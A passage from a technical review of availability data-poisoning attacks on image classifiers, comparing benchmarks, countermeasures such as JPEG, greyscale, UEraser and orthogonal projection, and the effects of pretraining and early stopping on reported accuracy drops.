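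PIL at least works on all five. In Yuan and Wu's tests, the older Return Favor Attack lowered a fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.57% to 37.79%, a corrected drop of 0.30. The same perturbations lowered a ResNet18's accuracy only from 91.92% to 88.76%, a corrected drop of 0.04. Yuan and Wu link this failure to the more complex structure of modern networks.

Comparisons between architectures often vary other parts of the training setup too. Yuan and Wu found that DeepConfuse lowered ResNet18's test accuracy by 51 points and DenseNet121's by 38, but they trained ResNet18 for 200 epochs and DenseNet121 for 100. They also trained their fully connected networks without augmentation. Differences like these therefore can't be attributed to architecture alone.

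### Two benchmarks

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found similar problems with other kinds of poisoning when they tested two targeted attacks and two backdoor attacks. They first recreated each attack's original set-up, then changed one part at a time. They report success rates, which can't be compared with accuracy drops. Each result is an average over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes.

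Under the original conditions, two targeted attacks succeeded 92% and 88% of the time. Data augmentation reduced those rates to 51% and 19%. The success rate of a hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim model was a ResNet18 instead of a variant of AlexNet, an older network. Models trained with SGD were also much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, which the original papers on the two targeted attacks had used. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that the original experiments were too inconsistent to compare the attacks fairly.

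Flips and crops, two of the augmentations they tested, weakened all four of these attacks. Liu and colleagues found the opposite for SEP and Targeted Adversarial Poisoning. Availability attacks are also sensitive to such changes, but a particular change may not affect them in the same direction.

*APBench*, first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, benchmarks availability attacks, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did for targeted ones. It covers nine attacks on training with labels and two on training without them, plus eight countermeasures and four conventional augmentations. All the perturbations are sample-wise. The main experiment uses the ResNet18 architecture for the victim model and for the surrogate in attacks that need one.

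Its countermeasures include bit-depth reduction, which allows fewer distinct values per colour, so rounding often removes small changes. Another, UEraser-Max, makes several strongly altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A third, AVATAR, adds random noise to the images and then reconstructs them with a pretrained diffusion model, a program that generates pictures by removing noise. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies in per cent.

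| Attack | Standard | CutMix | Bit-depth reduction | Greyscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 15.19 | 17.91 | 67.73 | 85.55 | 83.57 | 92.17 | 82.10 | 76.85 |
| Error-minimising | 20.78 | 22.28 | 37.94 | 92.03 | 80.72 | 93.61 | 75.62 | 82.51 |
| REM | 17.47 | 26.22 | 58.60 | 92.27 | 85.44 | 92.43 | 82.42 | 77.46 |
| Hypocritical | 70.38 | 67.12 | 74.82 | 63.35 | 85.21 | 88.44 | 85.94 | 81.49 |
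| NTGA | 22.76 | 12.91 | 59.32 | 70.41 | 68.72 | 86.78 | 86.22 | 69.70 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 6.27 | 14.21 | 70.75 | 11.01 | 84.08 | 79.05 | 87.75 | 79.92 |
| LSP | 13.06 | 17.69 | 53.86 | 64.70 | 80.14 | 92.83 | 76.90 | 81.38 |
| AR | 11.74 | 12.60 | 36.14 | 35.17 | 84.75 | 90.12 | 88.60 | 81.15 |
| OPS | 14.69 | 64.72 | 37.32 | 19.88 | 78.48 | 77.99 | 66.16 | 14.95 |

JPEG compression beats adversarial training against six of the nine attacks and takes a small fraction of the compute. UEraser-Max gives the highest accuracy against seven. Adversarial training has almost no effect on one attack, the One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS), presumably because OPS changes its one pixel by far more than the training radius allows. CutMix, which sometimes pastes over that pixel, helps much more.

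These comparisons also lack fully matched controls. The main table has no row for clean data, and the clean accuracies in the appendix come from standard training, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall under adversarial training comes from the attack.

A benchmark's ranking also holds only for its own settings. With greyscale images, accuracy under REM was 92.27% in *APBench* but 69.35% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy under LSP was instead lower in *APBench*, at 64.70% compared with 82.79%, though *APBench* used larger perturbations for LSP. On ImageNet-100, greyscale raised accuracy under the error-minimising attack only from 2.94% to 12.20%, and MixUp lowered accuracy under LSP from 38.52% to 7.85%.

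### NTGA tested again

Hapuarachchi and Xiong begin the newest re-evaluation of NTGA by pointing out that one earlier paper found the error-maximising attack stronger than NTGA, while another found it weaker. The error-maximising attack alters each training image to raise the loss of a network that has already been trained. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which introduced it as an availability attack, describes such perturbations as more potent than earlier methods and often able to push accuracy below random guessing.

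Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained ResNet-50, which they trained for 30 epochs with a small learning rate and no augmentation. The error-minimising attack was the strongest, leaving test accuracy at 30.76%, followed by OPS at 32.21% and DeepConfuse at 40.21%. The three weakest were NTGA at 55.32%, AR at 57.95% and the error-maximising attack at 76.56%.

These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. The test has no clean control, and pretrained weights can make an attack look much weaker than it is against a network trained from scratch. How the perturbations were computed may also matter. According to Liu and colleagues, error-maximising perturbations fail as an availability attack when computed in 20 steps but work with 250. Hapuarachchi and Xiong obtained their perturbations from the LSP researchers. They caution that the ranking depends heavily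 on the dataset and architecture.

They also tried adversarial training with a VGG19 and a radius of 4/255. Accuracy was 83.41% under NTGA, 51.09% under REM and only 12.20% under OPS. Their only control is a statement that a clean dataset typically gives around 85%, which is precise enough to show that OPS still works but not whether NTGA still has any effect. They count the error-minimising attack among those that adversarial training defeats, although accuracy under it was 72.41%, about 13 points below their clean figure.

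### Learning which alterations to use

A more recent countermeasure tries to find the right image processing automatically. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, first train a network on the perturbed images until it relies on the shortcut. They then search for the combinations of up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes, that raise this network's loss the most. A penalty discourages changes that would destroy the picture's content. They train the victim model from scratch on these altered images.

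They call the method GAA and compare it with UEraser and with random choices from the same operations. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet18 victim model. In every row, GAA learned its operations from error-minimising images.

| Training data | GAA | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 95.57 | 94.78 | 91.93 |
| Error-minimising | 80.0 | 77.29 | 83.88 |
| AR | 22.10 | 48.01 | 89.36 |
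| NTGA | 54.95 | 80.28 | 90.21 |
| SEP | 78.06 | 70.76 | 89.74 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 80.0 | 77.29 | 88.39 |
| DeepConfuse | 70.34 | 90.44 | 89.66 |

GAA did slightly better than random choice against the attack it had learned from, but much worse against AR, NTGA and DeepConfuse. When Dang and colleagues repeated the search on NTGA images, accuracy under NTGA rose to 85.88%, still below the older UEraser's 90.21%. The figures for the error-minimising attack and Targeted Adversarial Poisoning are identical in both the GAA and random columns, which looks like a copying error.

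The clean row is needed for comparison because each countermeasure affects ordinary training differently. Against DeepConfuse, random choice gives the highest accuracy, 90.44%, but this is 4.3 points below its own clean control. UEraser reaches 89.66%, only 2.3 points below its control. Random choice therefore produces the more accurate network, but UEraser apparently removes more of the attack's effect. Repeated runs would be needed to confirm either difference.

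Small details of a countermeasure can affect accuracy as much as the choice of countermeasure. Dang and colleagues report 83.88% accuracy on error-minimising images with UEraser's best order of operations and 69.24% with a poor one. *APBench* reports 93.61% for UEraser-Max against the same attack.

### The attackers' reply

Liu and colleagues accept that perturbed images will always contain usable features, so someone will always find a way to learn from them. They argue that an owner still succeeds in practice if a scraper has to spend a lot of computation and ends up with a worse network. Adversarial training does require much more computation. With seven steps per batch, it runs the images forward and backward through the network eight times instead of once. Dang and colleagues report that training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with UEraser takes 200 epochs instead of 30.

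Greyscale and JPEG take very little computation, which weakens the argument that undoing the attacks takes too much. The attackers have a stronger argument about accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a range of augmentations, JPEG settings and training radii against eight attacks, and even the best accuracy for each attack was 2.3 to 8.9 points below the 91.45% from ordinary clean training. The error-minimising attack was the easiest to undo and NTGA the hardest. UEraser-Max does better in *APBench*, with more than 90% accuracy for five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, however, it restored accuracy under the error-minimising attack only to 44.07%, while other studies report more than 60% for a ResNet18 trained on clean images.

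Attackers can also adapt to a known countermeasure. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe versions of the error-minimising attack and LSP that were redesigned to withstand transformations such as greyscale. A trainer can then try a different countermeasure, so the accuracy measured under any one of them, whether high or low, may not last.

A trainer has to notice an attack before choosing a countermeasure. Hapuarachchi and Xiong found that a simple linear classifier could fit 99.79% of the labels of NTGA's perturbed training images, compared with 48.04% for clean images. It fit only 48.75% for AR, so the same check missed that attack. Testing the finished network on pictures from a trusted source is more dependable. With 100 such pictures, the standard error is at most 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the 24.82% accuracy that the error-minimising attack leaves after ordinary training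 from the 89.15% it leaves after training in greyscale.

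## How starting weights and the stopping point change the result

Most of the drops reported so far were measured after the last epoch, on victim models that started from random weights. Someone who trains on scraped pictures may start from other weights or stop sooner. With 100 trusted pictures, they could test the network after every epoch, which takes almost no computation. With some attacks, they would find that the network was far better in the first few epochs than at the end.

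### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on perturbed CIFAR-10 images for 60 epochs and tracked their accuracy on clean test images throughout. With either AR perturbations or class-wise random noise, accuracy peaked early and then fell to about chance, so the final accuracy does not show the earlier peak.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe the same pattern in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*. For about three epochs, accuracy rose on both the perturbed training images and clean test images. Then training accuracy jumped and test accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that the network learns to use both the objects and the perturbations at first, but soon relies on the perturbations alone. The gradients that Liu and colleagues measured for AR fit this account, since they stayed aligned with the clean gradients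 until epoch 4 but were no longer aligned by epoch 10.

Some attacks seem to keep test accuracy low throughout training. Li and colleagues' training curves show this for networks with random starting weights, trained either on error-minimising images or on images from their own attack, BAIT.

### Several readings of one run

An experimenter can summarise a run like this in several ways. The last-epoch reading is the test accuracy when training ends. The best-epoch reading is the highest test accuracy at any epoch. The early-stopped reading is the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on a validation set, which is a set of labelled images held back from training.

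The table uses invented but plausible numbers. The control reaches 70% after three epochs and 94% at the end, while the victim model reaches 60% after three epochs and then falls to 10%.

| Reading | Control (%) | Victim model (%) | Raw drop (points) | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 94 | 10 | 84 | 1.00 |
| Best epoch | 94 | 60 | 34 | 0.40 |
| Early-stopped, perturbed validation images for the victim | 94 | 10 | 84 | 1.00 |
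| Early-stopped, a few clean validation images | 93 | 57 | 36 | 0.43 |
| Both networks at epoch 3 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0.17 |

Measuring both networks at epoch 3 makes the attack look weak, because the control hasn't learned much by then either. A matched comparison applies the same stopping rule to both networks, even if the rule picks epoch 3 for one and epoch 60 for the other. Measuring accuracy at the best epoch slightly overstates how well the scraper would do, because it uses the test set to choose the epoch.

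### What the trainer can see

Whether a real trainer would stop at the peak depends on the validation images. Images held back from a fully perturbed dataset are perturbed too, and Zhu and colleagues measured how misleading they are on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy on perturbed validation images (%) | Accuracy on clean validation images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, class-wise | 100.0 | 10.46 |
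| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99 | 10.02 |
| NTGA | 99.98 | 10.10 |
| AR | 99.98 | 13.63 |

Accuracy on perturbed validation images keeps rising as the network comes to rely on the shortcut, so early stopping on those images picks a late epoch and doesn't help. A few clean images are enough to roughly locate the peak in clean accuracy. With 100 of them, the fall from 60% to 10% is about ten times the standard error. That sample is too small to distinguish epoch 3 from epoch 4 if their accuracies differ by only a few points, but choosing the wrong one then matters little.

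A trainer with no clean images can still find signs that a dataset is perturbed. The perfect score is one sign, since a ResNet18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images usually gets between 91% and 95% on new ones. Zhu and colleagues also propose a test that adds half the full pixel range to every pixel value in the training images. This ruins most of what a network could learn from the pictures but leaves the perturbations usable. If a network trained on the shifted images still scores above 70% on the held-back ones, the dataset is probably perturbed.

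Dang, Hu and colleagues used a similar clue in a training method called Progressive Staged Training. Networks that rely on perturbations group their internal features by class into unusually tight, well-separated clusters. After each epoch, the program measures this clustering on 1,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 images. If the measure passes a threshold, the program restores the weights from the previous epoch and lowers the learning rate of the layers nearest the image. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the first such reduction almost freezes the shallower half of the network.

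For a ResNet18, the method raised test accuracy from 21.86% to 82.11% under REM and from 18.43% to 82.11% under AR, but only from 13.67% to 42.73% under LSP. It also lowered accuracy on the clean set from 92.41% to 82.43%, so REM's drop is only 0.3 points when the control is trained on clean data with the same method. The method needed no clean images, so a network can stay near its early peak even when the trainer can't measure that peak directly.

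### An attack with a timer

Yuan and Wu built the stopping point into NTGA through the setting t, the moment in training at which the attack should do the most damage. Its effect follows from the formula for the network's predictions. The similarity table K splits into independent directions, its eigenvectors, each with a strength λ, its eigenvalue. By time t, the network has fitted this share of the training labels along a direction:

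> 1 − e^(−ηλt)

If ηλ is 0.1, the share is about 10% at t = 1 and 99.8% at t = 64. If ηλ is 0.0001, it is 0.6% at t = 64 and only 34% at t = 4096. With a small t, the attacker therefore works on the directions that a network learns first. With t = infinity, every direction counts fully, including those that a network would take extremely long to fit.

The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies in per cent. Each of the first two victims was trained on data perturbed using a surrogate of its own type, and DenseNet121 was trained on data perturbed using the convolutional surrogate.

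| Victim model | Clean set | t = 1 | t = 8 | t = 64 | t = 512 | t = 4096 | t = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 49.57 | 36.05 | 35.01 | 32.57 | 25.95 | 20.63 | 43.61 |
| Small convolutional | 78.12 | 41.17 | 40.52 | 42.28 | 47.64 | 48.19 | 65.59 |
| DenseNet121 | 92.71 | 43.54 | 37.79 | 40.02 | 50.17 | 59.57 | 83.16 |

The best setting was t = 4096 for the fully connected network and t = 8 for the other two. Yuan and Wu suggest that convolutional networks learn more efficiently from images, so an attack on them has to take effect sooner.

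The version with t = infinity shows how much the stopping point can matter. For the infinitely wide fully connected network, the formula predicts that this version does more damage than any other after a million steps. Yuan and Wu stopped training their real fully connected network long before that, and t = infinity lowered its accuracy by only 6 points relative to the control, compared with 29 points for t = 4096. This version therefore ranks last with early stopping but might rank first after long enough training. A trainer who validates on perturbed images might stop at a different point, so the result also depends on which images the trainer can see.

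### Starting from pretrained weights

Many people who train an image classifier start with weights already trained on a large dataset, usually ImageNet. They replace the final layer to fit their own classes and continue training on their own pictures, which is called fine-tuning. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning every layer with training from random weights. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for a ResNet18, with corrected drops for pretrained CIFAR-10 in brackets.

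| Training data | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, pretrained | SVHN, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | not given | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67 | 82.72 (0.02) | 55.20 | 41.15 |
| REM | 15.18 | 74.46 (0.13) | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 (0.30) | 55.53 | 37.55 |
| LSP | 13.54 | 54.20 (0.40) | 36.98 | 38.91 |
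| Game Unlearnable Example | 13.25 | 23.17 (0.82) | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| BAIT | 10.18 | 14.40 (0.94) | 20.77 | 14.37 |

When training started from random weights, Transferable Unlearnable Examples lowered accuracy more than any other attack except BAIT, but it had almost no effect on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-100, three attacks lowered accuracy by less than a point. The pretrained networks did worse on SVHN, perhaps because features learned from photographs of objects are less useful for house numbers. The reverse mismatch also helped the attacker. A network pretrained on SVHN reached 49.00% accuracy after learning from CIFAR-10 images altered with Transferable Unlearnable Examples, compared with 82.26% for one pretrained on CIFAR-100.

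The pretrained control reaches 84.10% on CIFAR-10, which is lower than most networks reach from a random start. This may be because the standard ImageNet version of ResNet18 shrinks pictures heavily in its first layers, which suits large photographs better than 32-pixel images. Transferable Unlearnable Examples causes a drop of 1.4 points from this control, but the drop would appear to be about 9 points if it were measured from 92%.

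Li and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001, while training from random weights often starts at 0.1, and this difference may explain part of the recovery. But the starting weights also matter, since test accuracy fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time.

Overlap between datasets could also exaggerate the benefit of pretraining, since ImageNet contains many birds, dogs and trucks. To rule this out, Li and colleagues pretrained a network on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it on 100 different ones. Accuracy was between 51.98% and 59.44% under four older attacks, and 24.22% under BAIT. The experiment has no clean control, so the size of these drops is uncertain.

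### Which layers matter

Wang, Ni and colleagues tested what happens when the trainer freezes some pretrained layers, so that fine-tuning can't change them. A ResNet18 has four main blocks of layers, numbered from 1 near the image to 4 near the output. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracies, with corrected drops in brackets.

| Training data | Random start, nothing frozen | Pretrained, blocks 3 and 4 frozen | Pretrained, blocks 1 and 2 frozen |
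|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
| Error-minimising | 18.47 (0.90) | 43.15 (0.60) | 64.93 (0.32) |
| NTGA | 11.83 (0.98) | 14.57 (0.95) | 67.12 (0.29) |
| REM | 17.25 (0.91) | 24.83 (0.82) | 45.76 (0.56) |
| AR | 13.91 (0.95) | 12.41 (0.97) | 79.27 (0.14) |

Freezing the later blocks barely weakened NTGA or AR, but freezing the early ones removed most of their effect. Dang, Hu and colleagues had also found that early blocks mattered more. When they put blocks from a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images into a new network, early blocks protected it better than later ones. If the early layers learn to pick up the perturbation, the later layers receive a signal full of it, however well trained they are.

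These experiments leave out the common case, tested by Li and colleagues, in which the trainer starts from pretrained weights and freezes nothing. Another set of results from Wang, Ni and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the table. They report 66.77% for NTGA with the first convolutional layer and block 1 frozen, but their comparison of frozen blocks gives 29.34% for block 1 alone. Unless freezing the extra layer explains the gap, the two tests must have differed in some other way.

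### Competition with the shortcut

A network with random weights usually learns the perturbation pattern first, which leaves little training signal for learning about the objects. A pretrained network can already detect features such as wheels, fur and wings. It only has to connect them to the new labels, and the loss may fall before the network has learned much about the pattern.

A simple model shows how much pretraining can change a network's reliance on the perturbation. Suppose the network's score for the correct class is a × s + b × p, where s and p are the strengths of the object's and the perturbation's features, and training adjusts only a and b, starting from zero. Each step raises a in proportion to s and b in proportion to p, so the two parts of the score stay in the ratio s² to p². If the perturbation's features are three times as strong as the object's, they supply 90% of the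 score. If pretraining makes the object's features twice as strong as the perturbation's, the perturbation supplies only 20%. A clean test image lacks the perturbation, so only the object's part of the score remains. The model ignores the fact that training a real network also changes s and p.

Li and colleagues' measurements support the idea of competition. On error-minimising images, a pretrained network's weights changed about as much as on clean images, and far more than a randomly initialised network's did. The pretrained network's training and test accuracy also rose together, so it was learning about the objects.

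Wang, Ni and colleagues explain the results for frozen layers by saying that these layers filter out the perturbations. Natural images have most of their energy in broad, smooth variation, while the perturbations have relatively more in fine detail, to which pretrained early layers respond less. In the early blocks, they found a cosine similarity above 0.98 between the features of a clean image and those of its perturbed copy. This is weaker evidence of filtering than it seems, because a typical photograph and a copy changed by 8/255 already have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 before they enter the network. The result shows that the early layers don't amplify the perturbation, but not that they remove it. They ran a better test by pretraining networks with an extra penalty that made the early layers more useful for recognising objects. As the penalty grew, accuracy under the error-minimising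 attack rose from 66.47% to 80.57%.

### Attacks designed for pretrained networks

An attacker could respond by using a pretrained surrogate. Li and colleagues tried this with three older attacks. It lowered accuracy under REM from 74.46% to 56.08%, but made almost no difference for Transferable Unlearnable Examples and changed accuracy by only 2 points for the error-minimising attack. Wang, Ni and colleagues found that perturbations computed for one set of pretrained weights lowered accuracy to 28% on a network with those weights, but accuracy was 45% or more on networks with other pretrained weights. An attacker rarely knows which weights a scraper will download.

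BAIT changes the attacker's objective as well. For an image x of class i and a different class j, the attacker solves

> Choose the class patterns δ to minimise the average of ℓ(f(x + δ(j); ŵ), j),
>
> where ŵ minimises the average of ℓ(f(x + δ(i); w), i).

The lower line is ordinary training. The upper line requires the network to classify a cat with the truck pattern as "truck", so the pattern has to outweigh features that the network already recognises. The program trains a copy of the surrogate for one step, adjusts the patterns against that copy, and then updates the surrogate itself. The attacker makes the wrong classes harder in three stages, using first the class that the network most easily confuses with the right one, then random classes, and finally the least similar class. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with only the first stage, 20.60% with the first two and 14.40% with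 all three.

BAIT is less complete on CIFAR-100, where test accuracy is 20.77%, about twenty times chance, and the corrected drop is 0.64. Its patterns are also class-wise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a linear classifier to find and remove such patterns for five other class-wise attacks, which restored accuracy to between 87% and 90%.

Shallow Semantic Camouflage, the attack by Wang, Ni and colleagues, trains the surrogate so that its early layers respond to perturbed images much as a pretrained network's layers respond to clean ones. This forces the attacker to find perturbations that work despite those layers. On an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet18 with frozen early layers, the attack left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 32.96%, compared with 12.34% when the network started from random weights. The 32.96% can't be ranked against BAIT's 14.40%, because neither paper tests the other's attack and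 BAIT's victim had no frozen layers.

### The likelier starting point

Someone who scrapes a few thousand pictures to build a classifier would realistically start from pretrained weights. They are free to download, and fine-tuning them needs less computation and fewer labelled images than training from scratch. Li and colleagues and Wang, Ni and colleagues both describe fine-tuning as common practice. A drop measured from random weights is therefore likely to overstate the protection against such a scraper, sometimes by almost the whole drop. A fixed adjustment can't convert it into the drop from pretrained weights either, because the corrected drops on pretrained CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 0.02 to 0.94 for attacks that all worked from random weights.

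Companies that build pretrained models start from random weights, but one owner's altered pictures are a tiny share of the enormous collections they train on. The usual experiment starts from random weights and uses a fully perturbed training set, and few real scrapers are likely to face both conditions.

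## What low test accuracy does not show

When a victim model scores near chance, the standard experiment shows only that one training recipe fails on these images. It does not test the much stronger claim that every recipe would fail, or the strongest claim, that the images no longer contain usable information about what they depict. Near-chance accuracy therefore does not establish that the model learned nothing or that the images are protected.

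Low test accuracy does not show that the perturbation removed the information in a photo. An owner wants a perturbed photo of a cat to look normal, so a person can still see the cat, and the information about it must still be in the pixels. It is an open question whether a training program can be made to use that information.

### What the victim model learns instead

The victim models of Feng and colleagues predicted the class from the perturbation alone with about 95% accuracy on MNIST test digits and 73% on CIFAR-10 test images. DeepConfuse's noise generator receives the image without its label, so the noise can reveal the class only if the generator has inferred it from the image. The 73% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 77% that the same type of classifier reached after clean training. The generator has probably learned to recognise objects about as well as a classifier would, and to encode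 their classes in a pattern that is easier to learn.

Unlike this test, the one in which Liu and colleagues moved perturbations onto other pictures shows what the network relies on when an object is also present. Networks trained on PIL images nearly always followed the perturbation, while those trained on REM images rarely did. Networks trained on AR images followed it 99.52% of the time, and those trained on NTGA images did so 88.49% of the time.

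They also tested the victim models on clean versions of their own training images, whose perturbed versions had been used in every epoch. Accuracy was 31.33% for NTGA, 23.87% for the error-minimising attack, 22.42% for PIL, 20.02% for REM and 11.13% for AR. Except for PIL, these figures are at most about one percentage point above the accuracy on unseen test images. Near-duplicates of training images in the CIFAR-10 test set are therefore unlikely to raise the victim models' accuracy much, except possibly for PIL.

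### Shortcuts that a linear classifier can't find

The usual explanation for all this is that the perturbations are shortcuts, and a popular version adds that the shortcuts are linearly separable. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, it fitted 39.58% of the labels for AR and at least 99.9% for every other attack they tried. The figure for clean CIFAR-10 images is 54%, so AR's perturbations are harder to separate with a linear classifier than ordinary photographs are.

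AR computes each value of a perturbation from neighbouring values, using coefficients that depend on the class. Perturbations from the same class therefore follow the same rule but needn't look alike. A linear classifier can't detect such a rule because it gives each pixel a fixed weight, but a small filter that slides across the image can. A convolutional network with only two layers is enough to separate the classes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective perturbations have to be simple but needn't be linearly separable.

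By contrast, a linear classifier can perfectly separate REM's perturbations, yet the network in Liu and colleagues' test rarely classified other pictures according to the perturbations added to them. Linear separability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to rely on a perturbation.

Perturbed images, which are all a scraper has, are also harder to separate than the perturbations themselves. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier fitted only 31.48% of the labels of NTGA's perturbed images, less than for clean ones. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's version of the test, a linear classifier fitted 99.79%. The two groups may have trained their classifiers very differently, but their results don't explain the difference, so a linear check for NTGA is less dependable than either figure alone suggests.

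### Fitting a new last layer

A network can compute useful features of an object and still misclassify it. In a ResNet18, the layers before the last one turn an image into 512 numbers, called features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each class. If training on perturbed images spoils only the last layer, replacing that layer should restore much of the accuracy.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an existing technique called deep feature reweighting:

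1. Train a ResNet18 on the perturbed set for 60 epochs and save its weights after each one.
2. Freeze every layer of a saved network except the last.
3. Run 5,000 clean training images through the frozen layers and record their features.
4. Fit a new last layer to those features and the correct labels.
5. Measure accuracy on the clean test images.

They did the same with a ResNet18 that still had its random starting weights. A new last layer reached 35.97% using the features from these random layers. Only accuracy above that suggests that the network learned something about the objects from training on the perturbed images. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the best saved network for each attack.

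| Training data | Original last layer, end of training | New last layer, best epoch | Difference from random features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 7.96 | 69.99 | +34.02 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 66.79 | +30.82 |
| AR | 13.77 | 58.73 | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 57.12 | +21.15 |
| OPS | 15.35 | 47.70 | +11.73 |
| LSP | 25.75 | 43.31 | +7.34 |
| REM | 26.86 | 41.02 | +5.05 |
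| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56 | 39.56 | +3.59 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49 | 34.09 | −1.88 |

The two attacks that left the lowest test accuracy also left the most useful features. The rank correlation between the two accuracy columns is about −0.5 across the nine attacks. With so few attacks, this could be chance, but it does not support the idea that lower test accuracy means the network learned less.

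Targeted Adversarial Poisoning is the clearest case. Its perturbations contain features that networks use to recognise other classes, so the victim model learns real features and attaches them to the wrong labels. This fits the model's below-chance test accuracy of 7.96%. The learned features kept improving throughout training, as they did with NTGA. With AR and random noise, they were best in the first few epochs, when test accuracy also peaked, and then got worse.

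Whether "the model learned nothing" is true depends on the model as well as the attack. In a ResNet18, error-minimising perturbations did the most to prevent useful features from forming. With a vision transformer, the new last layer was at least 7.5 points more accurate than with random features for every attack, including the class-wise error-minimising one. With GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, the class-wise error-minimising attack left features 11.8 points worse than random. AR's features were 22.8 points better than random in a ResNet18 but only 1.3 points better in a VGG-16.

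The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence because each figure for trained networks is the best result from many saved networks, while the random baseline appears to come from only one. A lower loss than with random features is also weak evidence that a network learned something useful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues infer this for every network because the loss was lower for all the attacks, but the loss with random features was 2.379, slightly worse than the 2.303 from giving all ten classes equal probability.

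### What 5,000 clean images are worth

One objection is that the scraper isn't supposed to have clean images, and someone who had 5,000 of them could train on those alone. In the experiments on partly altered training sets, a ResNet18 trained on that many clean images, a tenth of CIFAR-10, reached between 69% and 83%. Only the best figure in the table, 69.99%, reaches the bottom of that range. The training recipes differ, but these results give no reason to think that a scraper would gain by fitting a new last layer.

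The experiment is still evidence about what the network learned, despite this objection. The new last layer has only 5,130 adjustable parameters and can use only what the frozen layers compute. If it does far better on their features than on random ones, the frozen layers must have learned something from the perturbed images, regardless of who owns the clean images. An owner who doesn't want a photo to contribute anything to a company's model has reason to care about that, even if the company never fits a new layer.

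To find out whether the perturbed images also have practical value, an experimenter would give the same clean images to three scrapers. The first would train a network from scratch on them, the second would use them to fit a new last layer to a network trained on the perturbed set, and the third would do the same with a network pretrained on unrelated pictures, which anyone can download for free. Each scraper would use some of the clean images, not the test set, to choose the best epoch. The experimenter should also vary the number of clean images, because with only 100, training millions of weights from scratch would work badly, and features learned from perturbed images might help more than they would with 5,000.

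### Removing a class-wise pattern

Some recipes recover most of the accuracy without any clean images. Class-wise attacks are especially exposed, because a linear classifier trained on the perturbed images tends to learn the patterns themselves. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use this in a method called orthogonal projection. They first train a linear classifier on the perturbed images for 20 epochs, which gives one list of 3,072 weights for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then convert the ten lists into ten directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, written as the columns of a matrix Q, and replace every image x with

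> x − QQᵀx

The second term is the part of the image that lies along the ten directions. If a truck pattern lies exactly along one of them, subtracting this term removes the whole pattern, along with any part of the picture that lies in the same direction. The other 3,062 dimensions don't change. They then train an ordinary network on the resulting images.

The table gives the test accuracies of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

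| Training data | No countermeasure (%) | Orthogonal projection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 94.37 | 90.16 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 |
| LSP | 25.75 | 87.99 |
| OPS | 15.35 | 87.94 |
| NTGA | 40.78 | 82.21 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 |
| REM | 26.86 | 25.83 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | 7.96 | 14.74 |
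| AR | 13.77 | 13.03 |

Orthogonal projection completely undoes class-wise random noise. It even works on OPS, which adversarial training barely helps against, because the linear classifier finds the one altered pixel. It fails on AR, as expected, because a linear classifier can't separate AR's perturbations. However, Zhu and colleagues report 84.69% for AR with the same method in their 2026 work on mutual information. Their figures for REM and NTGA are within about 4 points of those in the table, so a general difference in recipe probably doesn't explain the discrepancy on AR.

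A simpler method, subtracting the average image of each class, left accuracy at about 13% for both LSP and OPS. The average contains a blurred picture of the class as well as the pattern, so subtracting it probably replaces one class-wise pattern with another.

The matched clean control can also mislead when used with orthogonal projection. On CIFAR-100, the projection removes a hundred directions, and accuracy after training on the clean set falls from 74.14% to 26.78%. With the same projection, accuracy after training on images with class-wise random noise is 51.23%. The accuracy drop is therefore −24 points, as if the attack had helped. The projection removes the directions that a linear classifier learns from the training images. When the images contain noise patterns, those directions capture the patterns, but on clean images they help to identify the objects.

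### Other recipes for the same images

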